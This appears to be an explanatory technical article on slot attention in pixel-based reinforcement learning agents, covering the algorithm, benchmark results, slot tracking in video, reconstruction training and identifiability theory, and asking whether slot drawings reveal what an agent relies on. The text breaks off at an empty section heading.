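# Slot attention in pixel-based reinforcement learning agents, and whether slots show what the agent attends to

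## Pixel-based agents, objects and the question of what an agent attends to

Slot attention is a neural network module that turns an image into a small set of vectors, called slots, which compete to account for different parts of the image. It came out of computer vision research in 2020. Some reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error, now receive images only through these slots. Each slot can be drawn as a coloured region on the screen. Designers often present these drawings as showing what the agent attends to, but it is not obvious that they do.

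For example, an agent might play a version of Pong, the early Atari table-tennis game, with one ball, two paddles and a score display at the top of the screen. The agent moves the right paddle up or down, and a scripted opponent moves the left one. A side wins a point by getting the ball past the other paddle, and the first to reach 21 wins the game. The agent is pixel-based because it receives only the images, without a list of objects and their coordinates.

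### How an agent learns from a screen

At each step the agent observes the screen, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the change in the game score as the reward, so winning a point in Pong counts as +1 and losing one counts as −1. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Learning changes the policy to collect more reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.99, a point won fifty steps from now is worth about 0.61 of a point won now.

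The value of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from then on. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation for taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) sort learning methods by whether the network represents values, the policy or both. Some methods learn Q and take the action with the highest estimate, while others adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods use an "actor" network for the policy and a "critic" network for the value.

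Mnih and colleagues learned Q. Their network produces one estimate per action, and training corrects each estimate with the help of a later one. Suppose the agent moves up in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The target for the estimate is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′. Training then changes the network's weights so as to shrink (y − Q(s, a))². Most frames of a rally bring a reward of zero, so the effect of a point has to work its way back through these targets, step by step, to the frames in which moving the paddle made the difference. Now and then the agent takes a random action, so that it keeps trying things.

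This procedure does not specify which object on the screen matters. If some other cue predicts the reward as well as the ball does, the learning rule does not favor the ball over that cue.

### One vector, several objects

A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues stacked the last four frames, each in greyscale and 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The part of the network called the encoder turns this observation into a compact representation. The encoder is usually a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image to detect local patterns.

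In their network, two convolutional layers produce a 9-by-9 grid with 32 features in each cell. At this stage, the regions around the ball and the score are still separate. A fully connected layer of 256 units follows, and each unit computes a weighted sum over every cell of the grid. The action values depend only on the outputs of these 256 units. The ball, the paddles and the score can each affect any of these numbers, and the design reserves none of them for a particular object.

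Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate the "superposition catastrophe" with fruit in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If some units encode colour and others encode shape, a red apple beside a green pear produces the same activity as a green apple beside a red pear. In the Pong-like game, units for "ball", "paddle", "high" and "low" would leave it unclear whether the ball is high and the paddle low or the reverse, which the agent needs to know to play well.

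Convolutional agents win at Pong, so they clearly get around this problem somehow. One way is to learn units specific to each object, such as a unit for the height of the left paddle. Greff and colleagues point out that the features then lack a common format, which makes them hard to compare. What the network has learned about the height of one paddle may not carry over to the other.

An object-centric representation encodes the scene as a set of vectors, each meant to describe one object or region. The game might have one vector for the ball, one for each paddle, one for the score and one for the background. Greff and colleagues want the vectors to keep information about different objects separate and to describe all objects in the same terms. If the same position in each vector encodes height, for example, it is easy to compare the ball's height with a paddle's.

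Region-based representations are a halfway design. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as keeping the cells of the grid as separate vectors and letting a later network relate them. Each vector stands for a place, so a ball that crosses the screen moves from one vector to another.

Slot attention does not tie its vectors, called slots, to particular places or object categories. Because the slots are interchangeable, they could all end up with the same content unless something makes them differ. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises the remedy as an iterative, competitive assignment of a fixed number of slots to parts of the input.

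### Attention, autoencoders and world models

The "attention" in slot attention is a technical term for a kind of weighted average. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer architecture, defines it using three types of vector. A query represents what to look up, and each item has a key to compare with the query and a value to include in the average. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the ball, a paddle and the score display had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

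In ordinary speech, someone who attends to the ball is using information about it. People can easily confuse this sense with the technical one, especially when they look at a picture of attention weights.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns from images without labels. The encoder compresses an image, the decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Many slot-based models learn this way. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025), for example, describes how pixels become a map of features, slot attention groups the features into slots, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the slots.

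A world model is a network that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what will happen next, usually as a representation rather than as pixels. An agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them, as the agent Dreamer has done since 2020. Echchahed and Castro describe a trade-off in which the agent needs less experience but the system is more complex.

### Shortcuts, and the wish to see them

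The scripted opponent in Pong follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle quite well by lining it up with the opponent's paddle, without using the ball's position. Agents do learn this shortcut, a rule that works only as long as some regularity of the training environment holds.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that start from object positions, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

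The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Their own agents and ordinary convolutional agents both dropped to the level of random play. Agents that never received the opponent's position in training learned to play both versions, so the task was still possible.

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported something like it in a home-made version of Pong. Against an opponent that always tracked the ball, agents often won with 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching, the baseline agent could not get above 15 points after 10,000 rounds. The paper suggests that the paddle that always tracked the ball had given agents an extra indicator of the ball's position.

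In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested agents against a "lazy" opponent that stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. The score of an agent with pixel input fell from a perfect 21 to about −4. An agent that received a list of object properties instead of pixels fell from 21 to −21, losing every point. So an agent can rely on the wrong object even when its input lists every object separately.

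The problem seen in Pong also occurs in other Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In the road-crossing game Freeway, they made the cars stand still. Human players who had practised on the originals improved on 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents overall, lost more than half its performance on 10. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar problem outside video games, where agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools can pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt. This behaviour largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

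High scores reveal none of this, so people have looked for ways to see what an agent is using. The standard one is the saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the image matters to the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compute it by blurring a small patch of the current frame and running the network again. The saliency of the patch is

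S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the original input, I′ is the input with the blur, and π stands for the raw action scores before the softmax. A blur over the ball makes the ball's position uncertain. If the scores move a lot, the ball presumably mattered.

Saliency maps can reveal that an agent relies on a shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and, for some of them, coded the expert's next action in "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. Control agents got random pixels there. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed the difference clearly. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Given only video, 48% chose the agent that was reading the hints and 35% chose the control. Given saliency maps as well, 26% chose the hint-reading agent and 58%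 chose the control. The survey was small, but it shows why people want to see what an agent focuses on.

The real Pong shortcut was harder to detect. Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for their convolutional agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would have concluded that the agents were playing sensibly, yet their performance collapsed when the opponent vanished. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier found that, for their own Pong agent, little besides the agent's paddle was salient while the ball approached, which they attributed to the game's predictability. But that agent had a memory, and their method blurs only the current frame, so the policy could have used the ball's position from earlier frames without the map showing it.

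Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how carefully researchers were interpreting saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agent behaviour from 11 papers and found that only three were accompanied by any further experiment. Their own tests included Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the score display was often as salient as the figure the agent controls. When they altered the displayed score in several ways, the agent played worse by differing amounts, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent was using the display, but not how. They recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

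### The question about slots

Slots look like an improvement on this. In these agents they form a bottleneck: all information from the image must pass through them to reach the policy, so the policy cannot use anything they leave out. The slot-based agent also replaces the convolutional agent's 256 unlabeled numbers with a handful of vectors, each of which a person can draw on the screen and perhaps name.

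Suppose a slot-based agent plays the Pong-like game well, and its designer produces a picture with the ball in red, the opponent's paddle in blue, the agent's own paddle in green and the score in yellow. Can a person tell from this picture which parts of the image would change the agent's action if someone altered or removed them? Would the picture look different if the agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball?

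## How slot attention divides an image into slots

The coloured regions in a picture of the Pong-like game come from a clustering procedure that groups screen locations with similar features and summarises each group in one slot. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure and gives it in about ten lines of pseudocode, none of which defines an object. A group may be the ball, half a paddle or a strip of empty screen, depending on the features, the number of slots, the random starting point and the training.

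### From the image to the first slots

The encoder supplies a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. Mnih and colleagues' network would supply 81. Slot attention treats these vectors as an unordered set, so their order does not affect the result. To preserve information about location, the encoder adds to each vector a position code that depends only on the location's coordinates. When Locatello and colleagues left the codes out, the model still recognised properties such as colour and shape, but it located objects less accurately and separated them much less well.

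Each of the K slots starts as a random vector, drawn independently from the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose mean and spread the module learns in training. The slots differ only in their starting vectors, so two that started with the same vector would receive the same update in every round.

### One round of slot attention

Three rounds follow, with the same steps and the same learned weights each time. As in ordinary attention, linear maps give each location a key k and a value v, and give each slot a query q. (Layer normalisation first rescales the entries of every vector to a common mean and spread, which mainly speeds up training.) The score of location i for slot j is

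M(i, j) = k(i) · q(j) / √D,

where D is the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns the scores at each location into weights:

attn(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₘ exp M(i, m),

where m runs over all the slots. Drawn as a picture, the weights of one slot form its encoder attention map. The module then computes a weighted mean of the values for each slot:

W(i, j) = attn(i, j) / Σₙ attn(n, j),

update(j) = Σᵢ W(i, j) v(i),

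where n runs over all the locations.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with learned gates, updates the slot by combining this mean with the slot's old content. The gates control how much of the old content is kept. Another small network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then adds a correction. All slots share the same GRU and MLP. In tests by Locatello and colleagues, the GRU noticeably improved results, while the MLP was optional.

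Slot attention applies the softmax over the slots, whereas ordinary attention would apply it over the locations. Each location therefore has a total weight of 1 to divide among the slots, and if one slot's share goes up, the others' combined share must go down. The term "competition" in descriptions of slot attention refers only to this trade-off. With a softmax over locations, each slot would have a total weight of 1 to spread across the image, whatever the other slots did, so several slots could settle on the same paddle. Locatello and colleagues found that normalising over locations made the model significantly worse on both tasks they tried, which were rebuilding images without labels and predicting the properties of objects from labelled examples.

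This also means that no location goes unassigned. An empty patch of the Pong screen may match none of the slots well, but its weights across the slots still add up to 1, so its features contribute to at least one slot.

The division in W makes each slot's update an average, so a slot that covers only the ball gets an update as strong as one that covers half the screen. But other locations can easily contaminate the average for a small object. Suppose the ball fills one of 81 locations, and its slot has a weight of 0.9 there and 0.01 at each of the others. The other 80 weights add up to 0.8, so those locations supply nearly half of the slot's average.

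### A worked example

Suppose an image has four locations. Two are red, with the feature vector (2, 0), and two are blue, with (0, 2). Slot 1 starts at (1, 0.2) and slot 2 at (0.3, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the vectors themselves as keys, values and queries, omits layer normalisation, and replaces each slot with its weighted mean instead of using the GRU and MLP.

At a red location, the dot product with slot 1 is 2 × 1 = 2, and with slot 2 it is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Dividing both by √D, which is √2 here, gives scores of 1.41 and 0.42. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 for slot 1 and 0.27 for slot 2. At a blue location, the scores are 0.28 and 1.13, and the weights are 0.30 and 0.70.

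Each slot now moves to its weighted mean. The red locations supply 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.30), or about 71%, of slot 1's new content, so it moves to (1.42, 0.58). Slot 2 moves to (0.56, 1.44). Each slot is now closer to the colour it initially matched better, and the next round starts from these new values.

| Round | Weight of slot 1 at red | Weight of slot 1 at blue | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards |
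|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | (1.42, 0.58) | (0.56, 1.44) |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | (1.54, 0.46) | (0.46, 1.54) |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | (1.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 1.65) |

With more rounds, the weight at red levels off at about 0.91, so even here slot 1 still contains a little blue. A trained model can separate red from blue more fully because its learned maps can move their features further apart.

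In the same four-location example, competition separates the slots even when both start closer to red, at (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4). If the softmax runs over locations, each slot's weights don't depend on the other slot, so both end up at about (1.82, 0.18) and neither represents blue. If the softmax runs over slots, slot 1 starts with slightly more weight than slot 2 at red, and slot 2 starts with slightly more at blue. These differences grow, and after ten rounds slot 1 has a weight of about 0.9 at red and slot 2 has a weight of about 0.9 at blue.

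### Interchangeable slots

Swapping the two starting vectors in the example would swap the results and change nothing else. Locatello and colleagues prove that, for the whole module, reordering the starting slots reorders the output in the same way. A slot's number therefore has no fixed meaning. Because the starting vectors are random, the ball may be in slot 2 on one run and in slot 5 on the next, even with the same image and the same trained network.

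Because of this symmetry, any slot can hold any object, in the common format that Greff and colleagues wanted. A user can also add slots after training, since new ones come from the same distribution. When Locatello and colleagues instead learned a separate starting distribution for each slot, the model got slightly better at predicting labelled properties but worse at discovering objects without supervision, and it could no longer take extra slots without retraining.

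The procedure closely resembles soft k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means begins with K centres, assigns every data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The soft version lets a point belong partly to several centres. The simplified rule in the worked example is a form of soft k-means that uses dot products to measure similarity. Locatello and colleagues ran the simplified rule on real test images and got a segmentation score of 75.5, compared with 98.8 for the full module. So plain clustering of good features accounts for much of the full module's score, and the learned similarity and learned update account for the rest.

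The paper acknowledges that slot attention does not distinguish between clustering objects, colours and regions of space. The training loss and the decoder that reconstructs the image determine which of these the slots represent.

### The original results and the runs that failed

That comparison uses the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which measures how well predicted regions match the true objects. A perfect match scores 1 and chance scores about 0, though papers usually report the score multiplied by 100. The 2020 test images were simple. CLEVR6 contains computer-rendered scenes with up to six plain solids on a grey background, Multi-dSprites has up to five flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes has three Tetris-like pieces.

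Locatello and colleagues reported an ARI of 98.8 on CLEVR6, 91.3 on Multi-dSprites and 99.5 on Tetrominoes. IODINE, an earlier model that refines its estimates by repeatedly decoding the image, had scored 98.8, 76.7 and 99.2. Slot attention trained on CLEVR6 in about a day, while IODINE took a week on the same kind of hardware. A baseline that replaced slot attention with an MLP scored only 60.4 on CLEVR6. Slot attention still reached 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, but it dropped to 69.4 with white shapes on a black background, which is closer to a Pong screen.

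These scores measure the regions that the decoder draws for each slot, not the encoder's attention maps. For the attention maps, Locatello and colleagues report an ARI of 78.0 on the labelled task, in scenes with up to ten objects. They suggest looking at the maps to check whether the slots have specialised in unwanted ways, but say that more work is needed to determine whether the attention weights help explain the network's predictions.

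The scores also leave out the background. In most runs on CLEVR6, the model spread the plain background over all the slots instead of giving it its own slot. Only one of five runs with eleven slots learned to put the background in a separate slot. Locatello and colleagues considered this harmless, since the model could still tell objects apart.

The Tetrominoes average excludes one of the five training runs, which had cut the image into stripes instead of pieces. That run had a much higher reconstruction error than the others, so anyone training such a model could have spotted the failure without knowing the true objects. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

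Results varied more between seeds than the published averages suggested. In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained the original model ten times on CLEVR6. The average ARI was 97.1 (standard deviation 1.6) with the background left out, but 63.0 (standard deviation 42.1) with it counted. A spread that wide means that some runs did well while others failed almost completely. These failures did not show up in the usual score, which leaves out the background.

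In the failed runs, each slot held an object and a piece of the background, which Kim and colleagues call bleeding. They attribute this to the plain background of CLEVR6, which carries so little information that the model loses almost nothing by splitting it among the slots. On PTR, a set of images of objects with parts, the more common failure was stripes. They guess that the slots relied on the position codes because the objects were harder to pick out. Adding a small learned filter that smooths the scores before the softmax raised the CLEVR6 result to 89.9 and cut the standard deviation to 2.2.

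Locatello and colleagues are right that bleeding hardly matters for counting or separating objects, but it matters a good deal when someone draws a slot on the screen and labels it "the ball", because the drawing includes part of the screen where there is no ball.

### How many rounds and how many slots

In a trained model, the first round's attention maps often mix several objects in one slot, but the slots have usually specialised by the second round. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds during training because more rounds slowed it down. Running extra rounds after training generally improved the segmentation, especially in scenes with more objects than the training scenes contained.

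The number of slots is harder to choose. If there are too few, some objects must share a slot, and any spare slots still take some of the image because the softmax gives every slot at least a little weight. Spare slots did not seem to be much of a problem in the first experiments, where training on CLEVR6 with eleven slots instead of seven did slight harm. The paper recommends setting the number of slots to a rough upper bound on the number of objects.

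*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that models trained with too many slots split objects into parts, and that reducing the number afterwards did not fix this. Models trained with a sensible number were mostly insensitive to later changes. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) reports a similar result for its model, VideoSAUR, which was trained with seven slots. It got steadily worse with fewer slots but performed fairly well with up to twelve.

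Even a single image may have no correct number of slots, because people disagree about what counts as one object. In Imbue's *A PyTorch implementation of slot attention*, an independent version of the code, some slots hold whole objects and others hold parts. *HSA* (2026) trains coarse and fine slots together, with a little supervision, so that the model can divide a scene at more than one level.

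Other researchers let the number vary from image to image. The obvious method is to set a generous maximum and add a penalty for each slot in use. The trouble, which *RICOLA* (2026) also describes, is that the penalty conflicts with reconstruction, since more slots make it easier to rebuild the image. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, avoid the penalty and rate each slot by its encoder attention map. A slot "wins" a location if it has the largest weight there, and its quality is

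Q = (its weight at the locations it wins) / (its weight at all locations).

After three rounds of the worked example, slot 1 has the largest weight of any slot at the two red locations, and its quality is 0.82. A slot with a little weight spread over the whole image would have a quality near zero.

During training, QASA ranks the slots by quality and accepts them one at a time until they account for 80% of the locations, skipping any slot whose locations are mostly covered already. The decoder then rebuilds the image largely from the accepted slots. After training, all the slots compete for locations as usual, and those that get none are dropped. The designer still has to set a maximum number of slots, but raising it from 30 to 64 hardly changed the result on MOVi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. *RICOLA*, from November 2026, still describes choosing the number of active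 slots as a central challenge.

### Keeping a slot on the same object

Running slot attention afresh on each frame an agent sees would shuffle which slot holds which object. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduces SAVi, a model that instead starts each frame with slots carried over from the previous one. A "corrector", which is slot attention itself, updates the slots from the new image. A "predictor" then lets them exchange information and estimates what they should contain in the next frame. If slot 2 held the ball, it starts the next frame with a vector that already resembles the ball, so it is more likely to bind to the ball at its new location.

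The benefit was large on CATER, a set of videos of simple moving solids. Kipf and colleagues computed the ARI over whole videos, so an object counts as correctly found only if it stays in the same slot. Slot attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3, and SAVi scored 92.8. The low score mostly reflects slots changing places between frames, so it does not mean that the individual frames were badly divided.

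On MOVi++, a set of more realistic videos with scanned household objects in front of photographed backgrounds, most slots in SAVi and two competing models represented fixed patches or stripes of the image instead of objects. SAVi separated the objects only when the researchers trained it to predict optical flow, the motion of each pixel, and told it roughly where the objects were in the first frame. Given the centre point of each object, it reached an ARI of 78.3. *SAVi++* (2022) later used depth measurements as the training target for real-world video.

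The hints also affected what SAVi treated as an object. In one video of two green fists, SAVi tracked both with one slot when given a single box around them, and used two slots when given two boxes.

Carrying slots over does not guarantee that each one stays on the same object. When one object hides another, the hidden object's slot has nothing to match and can drift to something else. Kipf and colleagues show a heavily occluded scene in which SAVi loses track of objects and swaps their identities. After such a swap in a game, someone who had labelled slot 2 "the ball" would still read it as the ball, even though it now followed another object. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), a study of world models, still uses a SAVi encoder in some experiments, with seven slots and two rounds per frame.

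SAVi's training objective does not directly reward a slot for staying with its object. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, add such a reward. Their model, Slot Contrast, compares each slot with the slots of the next frame and adds the following loss:

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(s, s⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, s⁻) / τ) ].

Here s is a slot, s⁺ is the same slot one frame later, and s⁻ runs over the other slots. sim measures how closely two vectors align in direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a slot is more similar to itself one frame later than to any of the other slots.

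If the other slots come only from the same video, the model can reduce the extra loss by learning starting vectors that are very different from one another, whatever the video contains. Manasyan and colleagues therefore include slots from all the other videos in the training batch. Every video begins with the same starting vectors, so the model must use the content to tell slots from different videos apart. On MOVi-C, a synthetic set with up to eleven textured objects, the ARI over whole videos rose from 49.7 without the extra loss to 54.8 with slots from the same video only and 69.3 with slots from the whole batch. The gain was smaller on real YouTube videos, from 35.3 to 38.0. For objects that disappeared completely behind others, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose only from 16% to 21%, so tracking through full occlusion remained poor.

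In *Dual-State Slot Attention*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trace the swaps to two features of the design, one of which is that a single vector has to record both what an object looks like now and which object it is. The vector has to change as the object turns or passes into shadow so that the model can rebuild the current frame, but it has to stay the same for the model to recognise the object over time. Their model gives each slot two vectors, a local state for current appearance and an identity state that changes more slowly. The training signal for identity does not reach the local state.

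The other cause is the division that turns weights into an average. A slot whose object is hidden has low weights everywhere, but dividing by their sum scales them up. In one illustration, a slot with raw weights of around 0.05 ends up with an averaging weight of 0.128 at a location where the dominant slot has 0.194. The hidden object's slot then fills with features that belong to something else. To keep updates small for slots with no good match, Tran and colleagues multiply each averaging weight by the square root of the raw weight, which is about 0.22 for a raw weight of 0.05 and 0.95 for one of 0.9.

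On YouTube videos, Dual-State Slot Attention reached an ARI of 70.1 for foreground objects, compared with 63.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 49.4 for Slot Contrast. Slot Contrast's own paper reports 38.0, but it used a different test set-up, so the two Slot Contrast figures are not comparable. Tests on MOVi-C suggest that both changes are needed. The square-root correction alone raised the ARI with background but lowered the foreground score from 65.5 to 57.6, and adding the separate identity state raised the foreground score to 67.6. The method still fixes the number of slots in advance and does not solve the problem of long occlusions.

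### Results on photographs

Slot attention as published in 2020 does not work on ordinary photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) tested it on two standard datasets, PASCAL VOC, where most images show one or a few prominent objects, and COCO, which shows cluttered everyday scenes. Slot attention failed to find meaningful regions in either dataset with any of the slot numbers tested. The paper's model, DINOSAUR, succeeded by reconstructing the features of a large pre-trained vision network instead of the pixels, and most later models do the same.

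That pre-trained network has twelve layers, and DINOSAUR uses only the last. Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) found in *MUFASA* that slot attention divides an image differently depending on the layer. In one photograph of a person with a dog, it put both in a single slot when run on layer 10, while on later layers it separated them but added noise from the background. MUFASA runs slot attention separately on each of the last four layers, matches the slots whose regions overlap most, and merges each matched group into one slot with a small network. It can be added to existing models such as DINOSAUR or SPOT, a 2024 model that learns partly from the attention maps of an earlier trained copy.

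The table gives the mean best overlap for individual objects, in per cent. For each true object, the overlap is the area it shares with the best-fitting predicted region, divided by the total area the two cover. The first four rows come from Bock and colleagues, and the last comes from Ouyang and colleagues.

| Model | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original slot attention (2020) | 24.6 | 17.2 |
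| DINOSAUR (2022) | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| SPOT (2024) | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SPOT with MUFASA (2026) | 51.3 | 34.8 |
| QASA (2026) | 49.7 | 36.7 |

In the two 2026 papers, Bock and colleagues score the better of the encoder and decoder regions, while Ouyang and colleagues score only the encoder's, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. The large gain came in 2022 with the change of training target, and later gains have been modest, particularly on COCO. Even the best models' regions overlap the true objects by only about half on VOC and little more than a third on COCO.

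Some of the shortfall comes from slots that hold several objects of the same kind. Bock and colleagues report that their model tends to put several people in one slot when a photograph shows a group, and they regard this as a general problem of such models. Features from a pre-trained network mark a location as "person" more strongly than as a particular person, so a procedure that groups similar features will put people together. Many video games have identical enemies, cars or bricks, so the same could happen there, although most game screens are much simpler than a photograph.

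## How reconstruction training decides what a slot holds

Slot attention groups similar features, and training determines which features are similar. Most slot encoders learn by reconstructing the image, and training adjusts the encoder, slot attention module and decoder together to reduce the reconstruction error. A slot therefore comes to hold whatever helps redraw the image. In simple scenes, that is often a single object, though not necessarily one that matters to the game.

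### The mixture decoder and its loss

Locatello and colleagues decode each slot separately, using the same decoder weights for all slots. The decoder copies the slot's vector to every cell of a grid, adds a code for the cell's position, and runs a small convolutional network over the result. Without the position codes, every cell would contain the same vector, and the network would have little information about where to draw a shape. For each pixel, the network outputs three colour values and a mask score, which controls how much the slot contributes there.

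A softmax over the slots turns the mask scores at each pixel into weights, and the copy is the weighted sum of the slots' colours. In the notation of Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*,

(mₖ, xₖ) = φ(zₖ),

m̃ₖ = exp(mₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ),

x̂ = Σₖ m̃ₖ ⊙ xₖ,

where zₖ is slot k, φ is the decoder network, xₖ is the picture it draws from that slot, mₖ holds the mask scores, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The weights m̃ₖ form the slot's decoder mask. Training minimises the squared error

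L = ‖x̂ − x‖²,

averaged over the training images x.

Suppose one pixel belongs to a white ball (brightness 1) on a black background (brightness 0). For that pixel, the decoder produces white with a mask score of 3 from the ball's slot, and black with a score of 0 from a second slot. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the reconstructed pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and a squared error of 0.0025. With equal scores, the pixel would be mid-grey, with an error of 0.25. The loss therefore pushes the slots to divide the pixels sharply wherever their colours differ. Where two slots produce the same colour, any division gives the same reconstruction, so several slots can share a plain background without increasing the loss.

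### Why a slot tends to hold one object

When slots hold little information and are decoded separately, accurate reconstruction can require dividing the image by objects. Suppose an image contains only Pong's two paddles, so two heights describe the whole scene, and each of two slots can store one number. If each slot represents one paddle, it needs only that paddle's height, and the reconstruction can be perfect. If one slot represents the top halves of both paddles and the other represents the bottom halves, each slot needs both heights, because the decoder draws each slot's part from that slot alone. No smooth function can pack two independent heights into one number and recover both, so the slots can't store what this division requires.

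By the same reasoning, reconstruction training favours regular regions. A plain square takes fewer numbers to describe than a scatter of unrelated pixels. But a stripe of empty background also takes only a few numbers to describe, which fits the stripes and bleeding that Kim and colleagues found.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument about space into a theorem. This identifiability result gives conditions under which any model that fits the images perfectly must have recovered the true objects. Without such conditions, recovery is not guaranteed. In the two-paddle scene, one slot could store the sum of the paddles' heights and the other the difference, and a decoder that combined the slots could still redraw every image.

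The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A smooth, smoothly invertible function turns the hidden properties of the objects into the image, so two different scenes never look the same.
- The function is "compositional", meaning that in any given scene each pixel depends on at most one object.
- The function is "irreducible", meaning that nobody can split an object's pixels into two groups that carry separate information.
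- Every combination of the objects' properties can occur, although some may be much more common than others.
- The learned encoder and decoder invert each other exactly, the decoder is also compositional, and the slots together have exactly as many entries as there are hidden properties.

If all this holds, each slot contains all the information about one object and none about any other.

Irreducibility is a mathematical stand-in for "being one object". Let J be the matrix of how much each pixel changes when each hidden property changes slightly. Its rank counts the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. Two groups of pixels S₁ and S₂ carry separate information if

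rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) = rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂).

The top and bottom edges of one paddle each have rank 1, and together they still have rank 1 because a single height moves both, so they belong to the same object. An edge of the left paddle and an edge of the right paddle have rank 2 together, so they belong to different objects. The test depends on how the image is drawn, not on how often two things move together. The ball and the opponent's paddle therefore count as two objects despite their 99% correlation, provided they are sometimes at different heights.

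Brady and colleagues trained 180 small models on artificial data. Those that reconstructed well and kept each output dependent on one slot also recovered the true slots. The same tendency appeared in slot attention and two other models trained on images of two to four coloured shapes. These models had 16 entries per slot for objects with five properties, which broke the assumption about slot size, and they seemed to store information about other objects in the spare entries. Slots in agents are often larger still, commonly with 128 entries, so lack of space cannot explain why they keep objects apart.

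The assumption that each pixel depends on only one object also fails in ordinary images. Brady and colleagues point out that a pixel depends on two objects when it shows a reflection, a translucent surface, or the border where one object covers another.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for decoders that draw one picture per slot and add the pictures up, so several objects may affect the same pixel. The proof assumes exact reconstruction and sufficiently nonlinear drawing functions, but it assumes very little about how often different scenes occur. It does not cover the mixture decoder above, because the softmax makes each slot's mask depend on all the other slots. It also excludes objects that look identical. If two identical bricks in a game swap places, the image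 stays the same, so no encoder can detect the swap.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) brought the two results into one framework. It allows objects to affect each other's appearance, as when a cylinder reflects in a cube, as long as parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The 2023 theorems are the two simplest cases, and the paper proves one case beyond them. The researchers recommend limiting the total size of the slots and penalising decoders that mix slots. In early tests on simple scenes, a model built this way separated objects about as well as slot attention.

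### New combinations of familiar objects

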